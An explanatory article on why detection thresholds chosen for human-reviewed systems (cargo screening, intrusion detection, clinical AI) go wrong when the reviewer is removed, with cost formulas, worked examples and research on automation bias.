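# Why detection thresholds set for human-reviewed AI fail when the human is removed

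## Scores, thresholds and the people who check the flags

Organisations use automated detectors to search large numbers of cases for the few that matter, such as explosives in air cargo, break-ins in a network's logs or tumours on scans. A detector can list suspicious cases for a reviewer, who looks at each one and decides what to do. Or it can act on the case itself, keeping a suspect parcel off the aircraft or blocking a suspect user's access to an account, without a person making the decision. The software and its settings may be identical in both arrangements, but its errors have different consequences, because without the reviewer every error directly affects the parcel's owner or the passengers.

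Most detectors give each case a score, which is higher the more the case resembles what the detector is searching for. Someone picks a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. In assistive use, the system flags cases and a person decides what to do. In autonomous use, the system's flag, or lack of a flag, takes effect without a person deciding. The backstop is the person the designers expect to correct the system's errors before they do harm. A team may choose a threshold with a backstop in mind, then later remove the backstop without changing the threshold.

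### Counting the errors

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) uses the example of a hypothetical air-cargo screener that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain a threat.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a threat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

The four inner cells show the possible outcomes: 90 true positives, 10 false negatives (misses), 500 false positives and 9,500 true negatives. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of truly harmful cases that the system flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Medical writers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that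 are correct, 90 out of 590, or only about 15%. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, is about 1%.

A false-positive rate of 5% and a list of flags that is 85% false are thus two descriptions of the same machine. They differ only in what one divides by. Harmless items outnumber threats by a hundred to one, so even a small fraction of them swamps the true finds. In general,

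precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

If the screener's sensitivity stays at 90% and its false-positive rate at 5%, two thirds of its flags are correct when one item in ten contains a threat, but fewer than 2% are correct when one in a thousand does. For the same reason, precision measured on a test set can mislead. On a set that is half threats and half harmless items, the same screener would show a precision of about 95%. Cazares recommends such an artificial mix as an economical way to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate, provided that the tester then recalculates precision with the base rate expected in operation.

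*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), a computer security paper, gives the classic statement of the problem. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a positive result is correct about 1% of the time. He then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about twenty of which come from real intrusions. If a detector caught all of those records and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, its precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson says these inputs are assumptions, but the result is not very sensitive to them. He recalls that researchers in the late 1980s wanted such systems to respond to intrusions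 unsupervised. At 2% precision, about 49 of every 50 automatic responses would act against legitimate activity, whereas a security officer reading the same alarms would lose time and, Axelsson thought, soon start to ignore them.

### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless cases. Each threshold gives the detector a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, which together are called its operating point. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the point where the system flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are 100%.

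Because of that far end, a sensitivity figure is of little use on its own. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that, without a limit or penalty on false alarms, "rejecting everything would detect every error". A better detector has a higher curve, with more sensitivity at the same false-positive rate. Changing the threshold only moves the operating point along the detector's existing curve. The plot doesn't show the base rate, so the same operating point can have very different precision in two settings, and a threshold carried from one to the other doesn't guarantee what share of its flags will be true.

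Sometimes people simply keep a model's default threshold. *Common statistical concepts in the supervised Machine Learning arena* notes that many models by default count any case with a probability above 0.5 as positive, and calls this a naive choice. A more deliberate method weighs the harm from a miss against the harm from a false flag. Both depend on what happens after the flag, including what the reviewer does.

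### Four jobs for a person

Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, treat a computer alerting tool (CAT) and its user as a single system whose output is the user's decision. They warn against optimising the threshold "as if the CAT made the decision alone". Their example is a smoke alarm tuned to react to the faintest smoke. In theory it misses nothing, but its owner learns to ignore it and may end up less safe than with a less sensitive alarm. In their experiment, 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker, and the threshold that helped most depended on both the editor's ability and the difficulty of the passage. For abler editors on easier passages, the more sensitive setting cut errors by 30%. Cargo screening is a very different task, and the size of the effect will not carry over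 to it. But the result does show that a good assistive threshold suits a particular pairing of tool and person, so its success there is no evidence of how the tool would perform alone.

"Human review" covers at least four jobs, and they guard against different errors.

One job is to confirm or reject flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes notifying the parents of teenage users in rare cases where its system and trained human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Rejecting a false flag takes a reviewer a few minutes and doesn't affect the family. Checking flags can remove false positives, but it can't recover threats that were never flagged. Cazares's figures show both effects, although in her calculation a second, more expensive machine does the checking. Of the 590 flagged items, it clears 475 of the 500 harmless ones, which raises overall precision from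 15% to 78%. It also wrongly clears 2 of the 90 flagged threats, and another 10 threats were never flagged, so overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 88%.

Misses can be caught only if someone looks at the unflagged cases. In Gadala and colleagues' arrangement, the user sees all the information as well as the alerts, and so can spot an error that the tool missed. In Cazares's cargo hall, trained staff open only the flagged items, and the rest go onto the aircraft unexamined. Although people work beside that screener, it is assistive only for the items it flags and already autonomous for the rest.

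A person may also correct errors after the system has decided, through appeals, complaints or second opinions. Utah is trying out an AI system from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets pharmacists refer any AI-generated renewal to a physician and lets patients ask for a physician at any point. Such corrections work only for errors that someone notices. A customer will complain if the airline refuses a harmless parcel, but nobody complains about a missed threat until it does harm, so appeals protect far better against false positives than against misses.

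The least visible job is to supply the labels, the verdicts on individual cases that others use to set and check thresholds. *Tri-Reader* (2026) describes an AI pipeline for finding nodules in lung scans. Its developers tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50 on validation scans and counted the nodules missed and the candidates sent on to later stages at each one. They chose 0.20 because higher thresholds missed disproportionately more nodules. They could count misses only because the nodules in those scans were already on record. In the cargo table, a team that learns the truth about flagged items alone knows the 90 and the 500, so it can work out precision but not sensitivity, because the 10 are among the 9,510 items that nobody opened. The Utah agreement guards against this gap by requiring physicians' agreement rates for refused renewals as well as accepted ones.

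### From assistive to autonomous use

Scales of automation are much older than current AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely, through later work, to the familiar levels for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Each level is named for the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to take a consequential action. The observer can only read the logs and switch the agent off. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses four levels, one of which lets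 people override automatic decisions afterwards.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. So an increase in a detector's autonomy does not mean the detector has improved, and its ROC curve may be unchanged.

For thresholds, it is useful to track which cases a person sees. Four steps cover most arrangements, and each leaves different jobs undone.

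| Step | Confirming or rejecting flags | Looking at unflagged cases | Correcting errors afterwards | Supplying labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every case | All flags | All | Appeals and complaints | Every case |
| A person sees only flags | All flags | None | Appeals and complaints | Flagged cases only |
| A person sees only a sample | Sampled flags, often after they take effect | Sampled cases, if the sample includes them | Errors in the sample, plus appeals | Sampled cases |
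| Nobody looks | None | None | Only if an appeal can reach a person | None |

When reviewers go from approving every case to seeing only flagged ones, they stay busy, but they no longer search for misses or produce the labels that would reveal them. The threshold now also determines which cases they see. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the agent's designers settle that with a score, every action below the threshold goes ahead without approval. Some systems use two thresholds, decide the clear cases at both ends automatically, and send people only the doubtful ones in between. *Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN* (2025), which describes an astronomical image classifier of this kind, says that thresholds "define the areas of responsibility between the model and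 the human". Even at the least favourable setting, people had to check only about a tenth of the images.

Having people review a random sample instead of flags can restore one of their earlier jobs, which was labelling cases. If the sample includes unflagged cases, it also yields labels for some of those, which reviewing flags alone never did. But sampling stops few errors in time and finds rare misses slowly. A reviewer who opened 5% of the unflagged cargo would examine about 475 items and find, on average, half a threat.

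The Utah agreement sets out such a sequence. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. For a similar programme run by Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. In every phase, the cases that these systems escalate still go to a clinician, so only the decision to renew without escalating becomes autonomous. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported on results published in May 2026.

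A threshold inherited from assistive use can therefore be wrong in either direction. Suppose inspectors open every flagged parcel, and the airline sets the threshold low because it accepts 500 needless inspections in order to catch 90 threats. If the system starts refusing flagged parcels by itself, it turns away 500 harmless ones. Suppose instead that inspectors open every parcel, flagged or not, and the airline sets the threshold high because it uses flags only to mark the parcels that need the closest look. If the inspectors leave, every threat that scores below the threshold gets onto a plane. One cannot tell from the number alone how a threshold was chosen, so one has to ask which errors its designers accepted because they expected a person to catch them, and which of the four jobs that person was doing. Reviewers miss things too, so the person may not have caught all of those errors.

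## How the best threshold changes when the reviewer is removed

Working out whether an inherited threshold is too low or too high, and by how much, requires assigning values to the harm from each kind of error and to the reviewer's time. Most of the mathematics comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s. Including a reviewer requires four more numbers and a few lines of algebra.

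### The rule for a detector on its own

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more probable that score is for a harmful case than for a harmless one. Write p for the base rate, C_F for the cost of a false action (blocking a legitimate user, say) and C_M for the cost of a miss. Now take one case whose score gives it a probability q of being harmful. Acting on it costs (1 − q)·C_F on average, because the action is a mistake whenever the case is harmless. Leaving it alone costs q·C_M. Acting is cheaper when

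q/(1 − q) > C_F/C_M.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left equal the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Moving the base rate to the other side gives the standard rule:

flag when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) · (C_F/C_M).

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The version Swets and colleagues give also counts the benefits of correct decisions, so C_F is the difference in value between acting on a harmless case and leaving it alone, and C_M is the difference in value between missing a harmful case and catching it. The likelihood ratio at the threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so strict thresholds lie on the steep part of the curve and lenient ones on the flat part. Swets and colleagues calculate that differences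 in the base rate of HIV would shift the best likelihood ratio for HIV testing from 3,000 to nearly 1, even if C_F and C_M stayed the same.

When costs vary from case to case, as they usually do, one should average them first and then derive the threshold. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Getting caught in heavy rain is much worse than getting caught in light rain, and the best threshold for the average cost differs from the average of the best thresholds for heavy and light rain.

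Converting a likelihood ratio into a score requires a model of how the scores are distributed. The usual simple model assumes that scores for harmful and harmless cases follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime), which measures how well the detector separates the two groups at any threshold. If harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a likelihood ratio of L corresponds to a score of d′/2 + ln(L)/d′.

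### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a person now checks the flags. The reviewer confirms true flags with probability h and false ones with probability f. If the system fails to flag a harmful case, the reviewer still notices it with probability u. Each flag costs r to review. The expected cost of one case is then as follows.

| | System flags it | System does not flag it | Difference a flag makes |
|---|---|---|---|
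| Harmful case | (1 − h)·C_M + r | (1 − u)·C_M | Saves (h − u)·C_M − r |
| Harmless case | f·C_F + r | 0 | Costs f·C_F + r |

A flag is worth raising when its expected saving exceeds its expected cost:

q · [(h − u)·C_M − r] > (1 − q) · [f·C_F + r].

The same step with Bayes' theorem gives

flag when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) · (f·C_F + r)/((h − u)·C_M − r).

Adding a reviewer leaves the base-rate term unchanged but replaces C_F/C_M with a new ratio. In this ratio, a false flag takes a little review time and occasionally leads to a wrongful action, while the benefit of a true flag is only what it adds to the reviewer's own detection. Setting h and f to 1 and u and r to 0 gives the original rule, because these values describe a system whose flags always take effect and where nobody checks the cases it doesn't flag.

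Teams tend to measure h and forget u, but the benefit of a flag depends on the difference h − u. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, base their whole method on comparing what a person decides with a recommendation with what the same person would have decided without it. A reviewer who would find nearly all the harm unaided gains little from flags, however accurate they are. If (h − u)·C_M is no larger than r, flagging even a harmful case has no net benefit, and the best assistive threshold is one that flags nothing.

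For simplicity, the table assumes that the reviewer never acts against a harmless case that the system left unflagged. If the reviewer does so with probability g, then f − g replaces f.

These probabilities have to come from records of what reviewers did. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, Lonkar (2026) asks evaluators to keep separate counts of the machine errors that reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct outputs they change unnecessarily and the cases they pass on as ambiguous. In a flagging system, the accepted errors among the flags give f, and the true flags that reviewers overturn give 1 − h. Estimating u requires a record of harm among the unflagged cases, which is harder to get.

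Comparing the two rules shows which way an old threshold is wrong. After some rearranging, the assistive threshold is the more lenient of the two when

h − u − f > r · (1/C_F + 1/C_M).

A team can tell whether its threshold should go up or down knowing only how its reviewers behave and what errors and reviews cost. To work out how far to move it, the team also needs the base rate, p, and the detector's quality, d′.

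### When the reviewer checks only the flags

This example uses invented numbers. There are 100,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, so 1,000 are harmful. The loss is 100 units for a miss, 10 for a false action and 0.5 for a review. The reviewer confirms 95% of true flags and 5% of false ones, though real reviewers may do considerably worse. The reviewer never looks at unflagged cases, so u is 0. The tool has a d′ of 2.

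With the reviewer in place, the cost ratio is (0.05 × 10 + 0.5)/(0.95 × 100 − 0.5), or 1/94.5. Multiplying this by the base-rate odds of 99 to 1 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 and a threshold score of 1.02. For the tool alone, the cost ratio is 10/100, the likelihood ratio is 9.9 and the threshold score is 2.15. Removing the reviewer therefore raises the probability of harm above which an item should be flagged from about 1% to about 9%.

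| | Reviewer present | Reviewer gone, old threshold | Reviewer gone, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's sensitivity | 84% | 84% | 44% |
| Tool's false-positive rate | 15% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Harmful cases that get through | 206 | 164 | 558 |
| Harmless cases acted on | 760 | 15,160 | 1,580 |
| Cost of misses | 20,600 | 16,400 | 55,800 |
| Cost of false actions | 7,600 | 151,600 | 15,800 |
| Cost of review | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
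| Total cost | 36,200 | 168,000 | 71,600 |

If the reviewer is removed and the threshold stays the same, total damage rises from about 36,000 to 168,000. With the detector switched off, the total would be 100,000, all from missing the 1,000 harmful cases. The detector was well worth using with a reviewer, but at the same threshold without one, it does more damage than having no detector. Almost all of that damage comes from the roughly 15,000 harmless cases that the reviewer used to clear. Misses fall slightly because there is no reviewer to reject 42 correct flags, so a team that monitored only missed harm would see an improvement.

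The new threshold cuts the total cost to about 72,000, which removes nearly three quarters of the increase. That is still twice the original cost, and the money goes on a different kind of error. The tool now misses 558 of every 1,000 harmful cases, compared with 206 when there was a reviewer. This is the cheapest threshold without a reviewer at these prices, but an organisation that used it would break any promise to stop most of the harm.

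No threshold would let the tool alone match the tool and reviewer together, because the reviewer added information as well as compensating for the threshold. Together they stopped 79% of the harmful cases while acting on fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. A single detector would need a d′ of about 3.2 to match both rates, but this tool's d′ is 2. Even at its own best threshold, the tool would need a d′ of about 2.95 to match just the pair's total cost.

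How much is lost by removing the reviewer depends heavily on the reviewer. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates the best d′ that a person and an alert can reach together when the person also sees the underlying evidence. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the alert has a d′ of 2 and the person has 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, so even a person who combines the evidence perfectly adds almost nothing. People often combine it badly. In experiments that the paper reviews, participants gave accurate alerts too little weight, and Meyer and Kuchar conclude that the better detector alone may beat the pair.

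The cost formula gives the same result. If the reviewer in the example confirms only 60% of true flags and 30% of false ones, and everything else stays the same, the tool and reviewer together cost about 78,000 even at the best threshold for that reviewer. The tool alone costs 72,000 at its own best threshold. Removing this reviewer would therefore be an improvement, but a team can only know that if it has measured h and f.

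### When the reviewer looks at everything

Now suppose the reviewer reads every case, flagged or not, and finds 80% of the unflagged harm. A flag triggers an additional, slower check that costs 2 units. Everything else stays as before.

The cost ratio becomes (0.5 + 2)/(15 − 2), or 2.5/13, because a flag on a harmful case now raises the chance of catching it by only 15 percentage points. The likelihood ratio at the threshold rises to 19 and the threshold score to 2.47, stricter than the 2.15 that is best for the tool alone. The tool flags about 32% of the harmful cases and 0.7% of the harmless ones. Despite the low detection rate, this threshold is correct for a tool that aids this reviewer, and only about 150 of every 1,000 harmful cases get past them both.

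Removing the reviewer raises misses to about 680 per 1,000 and the total cost from about 17,500 to 74,800. This time the re-derived threshold is lower than the original. It is again 2.15, because without a reviewer the best threshold depends only on the base rate, the two error costs and d′. Lowering the threshold reduces misses to 558, but the extra false actions offset most of the benefit, so the total cost falls only to 71,600, reversing about 6% of the increase.

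The two examples end at the same threshold and the same cost, but they start on opposite sides. In the first, most of the harm comes from keeping the old threshold, so changing it helps a lot. In the second, the reviewer was finding about 546 harmful cases that the tool had not flagged, and no setting of the tool can replace that work. A team that learned from the first example to tighten its thresholds whenever it removes reviewers would make the second system worse.

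The 17,500 excludes the cost of the reviewer's basic reading time, because that cost is the same at every threshold. But it does affect the decision to remove the reviewer. With these numbers, removal lowers the total cost if reading costs more than about 0.54 units per case. An organisation may reasonably accept the extra misses to save that labour, but it should count them when it decides.

### When no threshold is good enough

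Organisations often set a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity instead of minimising cost. They then ask the engineers to find a threshold that meets both, but sometimes no threshold does.

Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the area below it, so that z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.99) about 2.33. To reach a given specificity, the threshold must lie at least z(specificity) above the mean of the harmless scores. To reach a given sensitivity, it must lie at least z(sensitivity) below the mean of the harmful scores. The two means are d′ apart, so both conditions can hold only if

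d′ ≥ z(sensitivity) + z(specificity).

| Required sensitivity and specificity | Smallest d′ that allows both |
|---|---|
| 84% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 4.65 |

The tool in the examples, with a d′ of 2, would have to flag about 63% of harmless cases to reach 99% sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar use the same relation in reverse to estimate d′ from a single observed operating point. By this method, Cazares's cargo screener, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, has an estimated d′ of about 2.9, which is too low to expect both 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity at any threshold.

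The formula assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. Real scores often don't fit this assumption, especially in the tails, which determine whether a requirement of 99% or more can be met. With enough labelled cases, one can avoid the assumption by checking whether any point on the measured ROC curve meets both requirements.

Even a detector that passes may raise too many false alarms to be usable where harm is very rare. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. In normal operation, it would have produced about 5 million false alarms for every real bomb. They also mention that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but no limit on false alarms, a requirement any manufacturer can meet by lowering the threshold.

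When no threshold works, the remaining choices are to use a better detector, weaken the requirements or keep people for some of the cases. For example, in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) propose having people decide the cases that score between two thresholds.

### The same mistake in reverse

Researchers first found the reverse problem, in which a threshold chosen for a machine alone is used when a human is also checking. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied control rooms, automated factories and flight decks, where an alarm monitors a process and a human operator monitors both. Designers usually set the alarm to the threshold that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors with partly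 overlapping evidence, and showed mathematically that this threshold isn't the best one for the two together. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

The first worked example shows how large this effect can be. The reviewer and tool together cost about 60,000 when the tool is set to 2.15, the best threshold for the tool alone, but 36,000 when it is set to 1.02. Because the best thresholds for the pair and for the tool alone differ, a threshold chosen for the pair is wrong once the reviewer is removed.

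The threshold doesn't always shift in the direction that example shows. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report Sorkin and Woods's finding that an operator with an alarm may do better than one without only if false alarms are fairly rare. That supports a strict assistive threshold, whereas the first example has a very lenient one. The two results concern different jobs. The control-room operator sees the whole process but has limited attention, so false alarms take time away from detection the operator could have done unaided. The reviewer in the first example sees only flags and handles 16,000 of them without tiring.

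*On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments* (Veit, Wilber and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which the best threshold depended on how much time reviewers had. An image classifier drew boxes around objects it classified as cars, and paid workers removed the false ones until their time ran out. The researchers varied the classifier's threshold and the workers' time, and scored the final result with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. As workers got more time, the best threshold moved towards values that made the classifier less accurate on its own, presumably because workers could delete a false box but couldn't add a missing one.

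When the workers in that experiment have no time at all, the classifier is operating autonomously. Veit and colleagues found that the best threshold for that case was no longer the best once people had time to help. This implies that a team that chose its threshold with plenty of workers available and then dismissed them would have a less accurate classifier than it could have had. The evidence is narrow. It comes from one set of car pictures and one type of classifier, and it measures accuracy without considering whether some errors are worse than others. But it does confirm the basic prediction with real detector scores, which don't have to follow a bell curve.

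Designers sometimes fit the model itself to the person, as well as the threshold. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained models to maximise the expected payoff of a team in which a person accepts the model's confident answers and solves the other cases unaided. The aim was to let a model be weak on cases the person would handle anyway. On a credit-risk dataset, this training cut a simple model's accuracy from 73% to 48%, while the team's expected payoff rose slightly, from 0.487 to 0.500. The experiment assumed that the person was always right, and the team would earn exactly 0.500 if the person solved every case, so the model had apparently ended up leaving every case to the person. The payoff calculated from actual right and wrong answers fell, so the method didn't clearly help even the team. But it shows that optimising a model for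 a team can make it much less useful alone. Such a model needs retraining, rather than a new threshold, before anyone runs it without the person.

### Reviewers who don't stay the same

The cost formula's weakest point is that it treats h, f and u as constants, even though a sensible reviewer takes the tool's threshold into account. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) explain that, ideally, a person should need less evidence to declare a problem after an alarm and more evidence when there is no alarm.

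Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the person and the alert both have a d′ of 1, problems are as common as non-problems, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The cut-offs they calculate imply that an ideal reviewer would confirm 97% of true alarms and 79% of false ones, and would catch 57% of the problems the alert missed. Without an alert, the same person would catch 88% of all problems. The first three figures depend on where the designer sets the alert's threshold, so changing the threshold also changes the figures used to choose it. As Meyer and Kuchar point out, the designer has to solve for the person's threshold and the alert's together.

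Real people shift as well, though less neatly. In two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while an imperfect alert warned them of nearby traffic. In the first experiment, the alert caught 78% of conflicts and gave false warnings for 29% of harmless encounters. In the second, a lower threshold raised these rates to 91% and 47%. The pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false warnings, but their steering improved. Wickens and Colcombe judged the lower threshold worthwhile overall. The drop in compliance complicates the cost formula because h and f fall as the threshold does. In the first worked example, 95% of the 16,000 flags are false, and few reviewers would still confirm 95% of the true ones after reading thousands of false ones. If h falls, the lenient threshold is less attractive than the formula suggests.

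Skill can also change over months or years. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for when an automated checker does most of the checking. In its numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker has no routine practice, and its staff catch only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75% at an organisation with a less informative checker. These figures are modelled, not observed, but they suggest that values of h and u measured at launch may not stay accurate.

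The formula also assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch a harmful case with a low score as one with a high score. But the same blurred image or ambiguous message often misleads both the tool and the reviewer. Meyer and Kuchar note that this overlap reduces the benefit of combining the two. It also makes u hard to estimate, because the harmful cases that the tool doesn't flag are likely to be the difficult ones. Suppose the reviewer in the second example finds only 60% of the harmful cases that the tool doesn't flag, instead of the assumed 80%. At the same threshold, about 290 of every 1,000 harmful cases would get through with the reviewer in place, instead of 150, and removing the reviewer would add fewer misses than the calculation predicts. A team using the formula should therefore measure u on harmful cases that scored below the threshold, with the flags shown as reviewers normally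 see them.

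## How much human reviewers actually catch

A reviewer has some chance of confirming a true flag (h), confirming a false one (f), and noticing harm the tool didn't flag (u). These chances change with how often the flags are false, how many flags the reviewer has already handled, and what the reviewer infers when the tool flags nothing.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool even when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where a clinician fails to act because the tool gave no prompt. Commission errors raise f, and omission errors lower u. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore a tool that is often wrong. It usefully lowers f but also lowers h.

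Wickens and Colcombe call acting when an alarm sounds "compliance" and relaxing when it doesn't "reliance". Lowering the threshold should reduce compliance and increase reliance, so people would check unflagged cases less carefully.

### How far a flag should move a reviewer

People should defer to a tool to some extent. Meyer and Kuchar calculate how far a person's cut-off should move after an alert or after silence. In their example, the person and the alert system both have a d′ of 1, and harmless cases average −0.5 on the person's scale while harmful ones average +0.5. The best cut-off is −0.69 without an alert system, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 after silence. The shift is larger after silence because this system has a lenient threshold, so it sounds for many harmless cases and misses few harmful ones. The right distance between the two cut-offs, expressed as a ratio of likelihood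 ratios, depends only on the system's hit and false-alarm rates, not on the person's skill or how serious each kind of error is.

Even an ideal reviewer makes some errors because of the tool, and automation bias in the strict sense refers only to errors beyond these.

The table applies the model to a person with a d′ of 1, assuming that half of all cases are harmful, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the aid uses its own best threshold.

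| | Aid much better (d′ of 2) | Aid worse (d′ of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, correct decisions | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Aid alone | 84.1% | 59.9% |
| Together, ideal shift | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Together, half the ideal shift | 82.3% | 70.2% |
| Together, three times the ideal shift | 84.1% | 66.9% |

With the better aid, the person has to make about 70% of the ideal shift before the pair matches the aid alone, and even perfect judgement beats the aid by less than one percentage point. With the worse aid, the danger is that the person trusts it too much. With either aid, the pair can do only slightly better than its better member, but it can do worse by a larger margin.

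People tend to err in the more harmful direction. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants gave accurate aids too little weight, a habit psychologists call "sluggish beta", but they also kept responding to warnings that had no connection with the state of the system. According to Wickens and Colcombe, when an aid's reliability falls below about 75%, or a d′ of about 1.35, people may continue to depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

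### What false flags do

The cry-wolf effect is real, but its size varies widely. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their cockpit alert, pilots took up to about a second longer to respond in some conditions. But they were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic than the pilots in the first experiment, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. The alert had hardly improved, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain. They suggest that slower responses gave the pilots more time to see a conflict develop. Even at the lower threshold, 70% of alerts were true, and they advise against assuming the same benefit where most alerts are false. Most of the detectors in the earlier examples produce far more false alerts than true ones.

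False flags can also reduce detection in unflagged areas. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers missed more signs of possible cancer in unprompted areas as the rate of false prompts rose. Their possible explanations include distraction, mental load and readers assuming that unprompted areas are clear. A lenient threshold may therefore lower u as well as h, and a team that measures the reviewer once and then changes the threshold will miss both losses.

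In Gadala and colleagues' spell-checker experiment, each person edited one easy and one difficult passage at each of two settings. The sensitive setting highlighted every misspelling and many correct words, while the stricter one highlighted fewer of both. For a given difficulty, the tool made the same total number of errors at both settings, so only the mix of misses and false flags changed. Averaged over everyone, the setting made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the stricter one.

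That average combined opposite effects. On easy passages, the sensitive setting helped the stronger editors, while the weaker ones did better with the stricter setting. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the choice made almost no difference to the stronger ones. The evidence is uneven. The interaction between ability and threshold was statistically significant in only one of eight tests, although the three-way interaction with difficulty was significant in three of four. The 35 participants who preferred one setting chose the one that had helped them no more often than chance would predict, so asking reviewers whether a threshold works for them is a weak substitute for counting their errors.

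### Clinicians with a wrong tool

Medicine has the most recent evidence on automation bias, and estimates of the effect range from negligible to large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to clinical practice because the product was simulated.

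Reviewers can still be misled by AI errors after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

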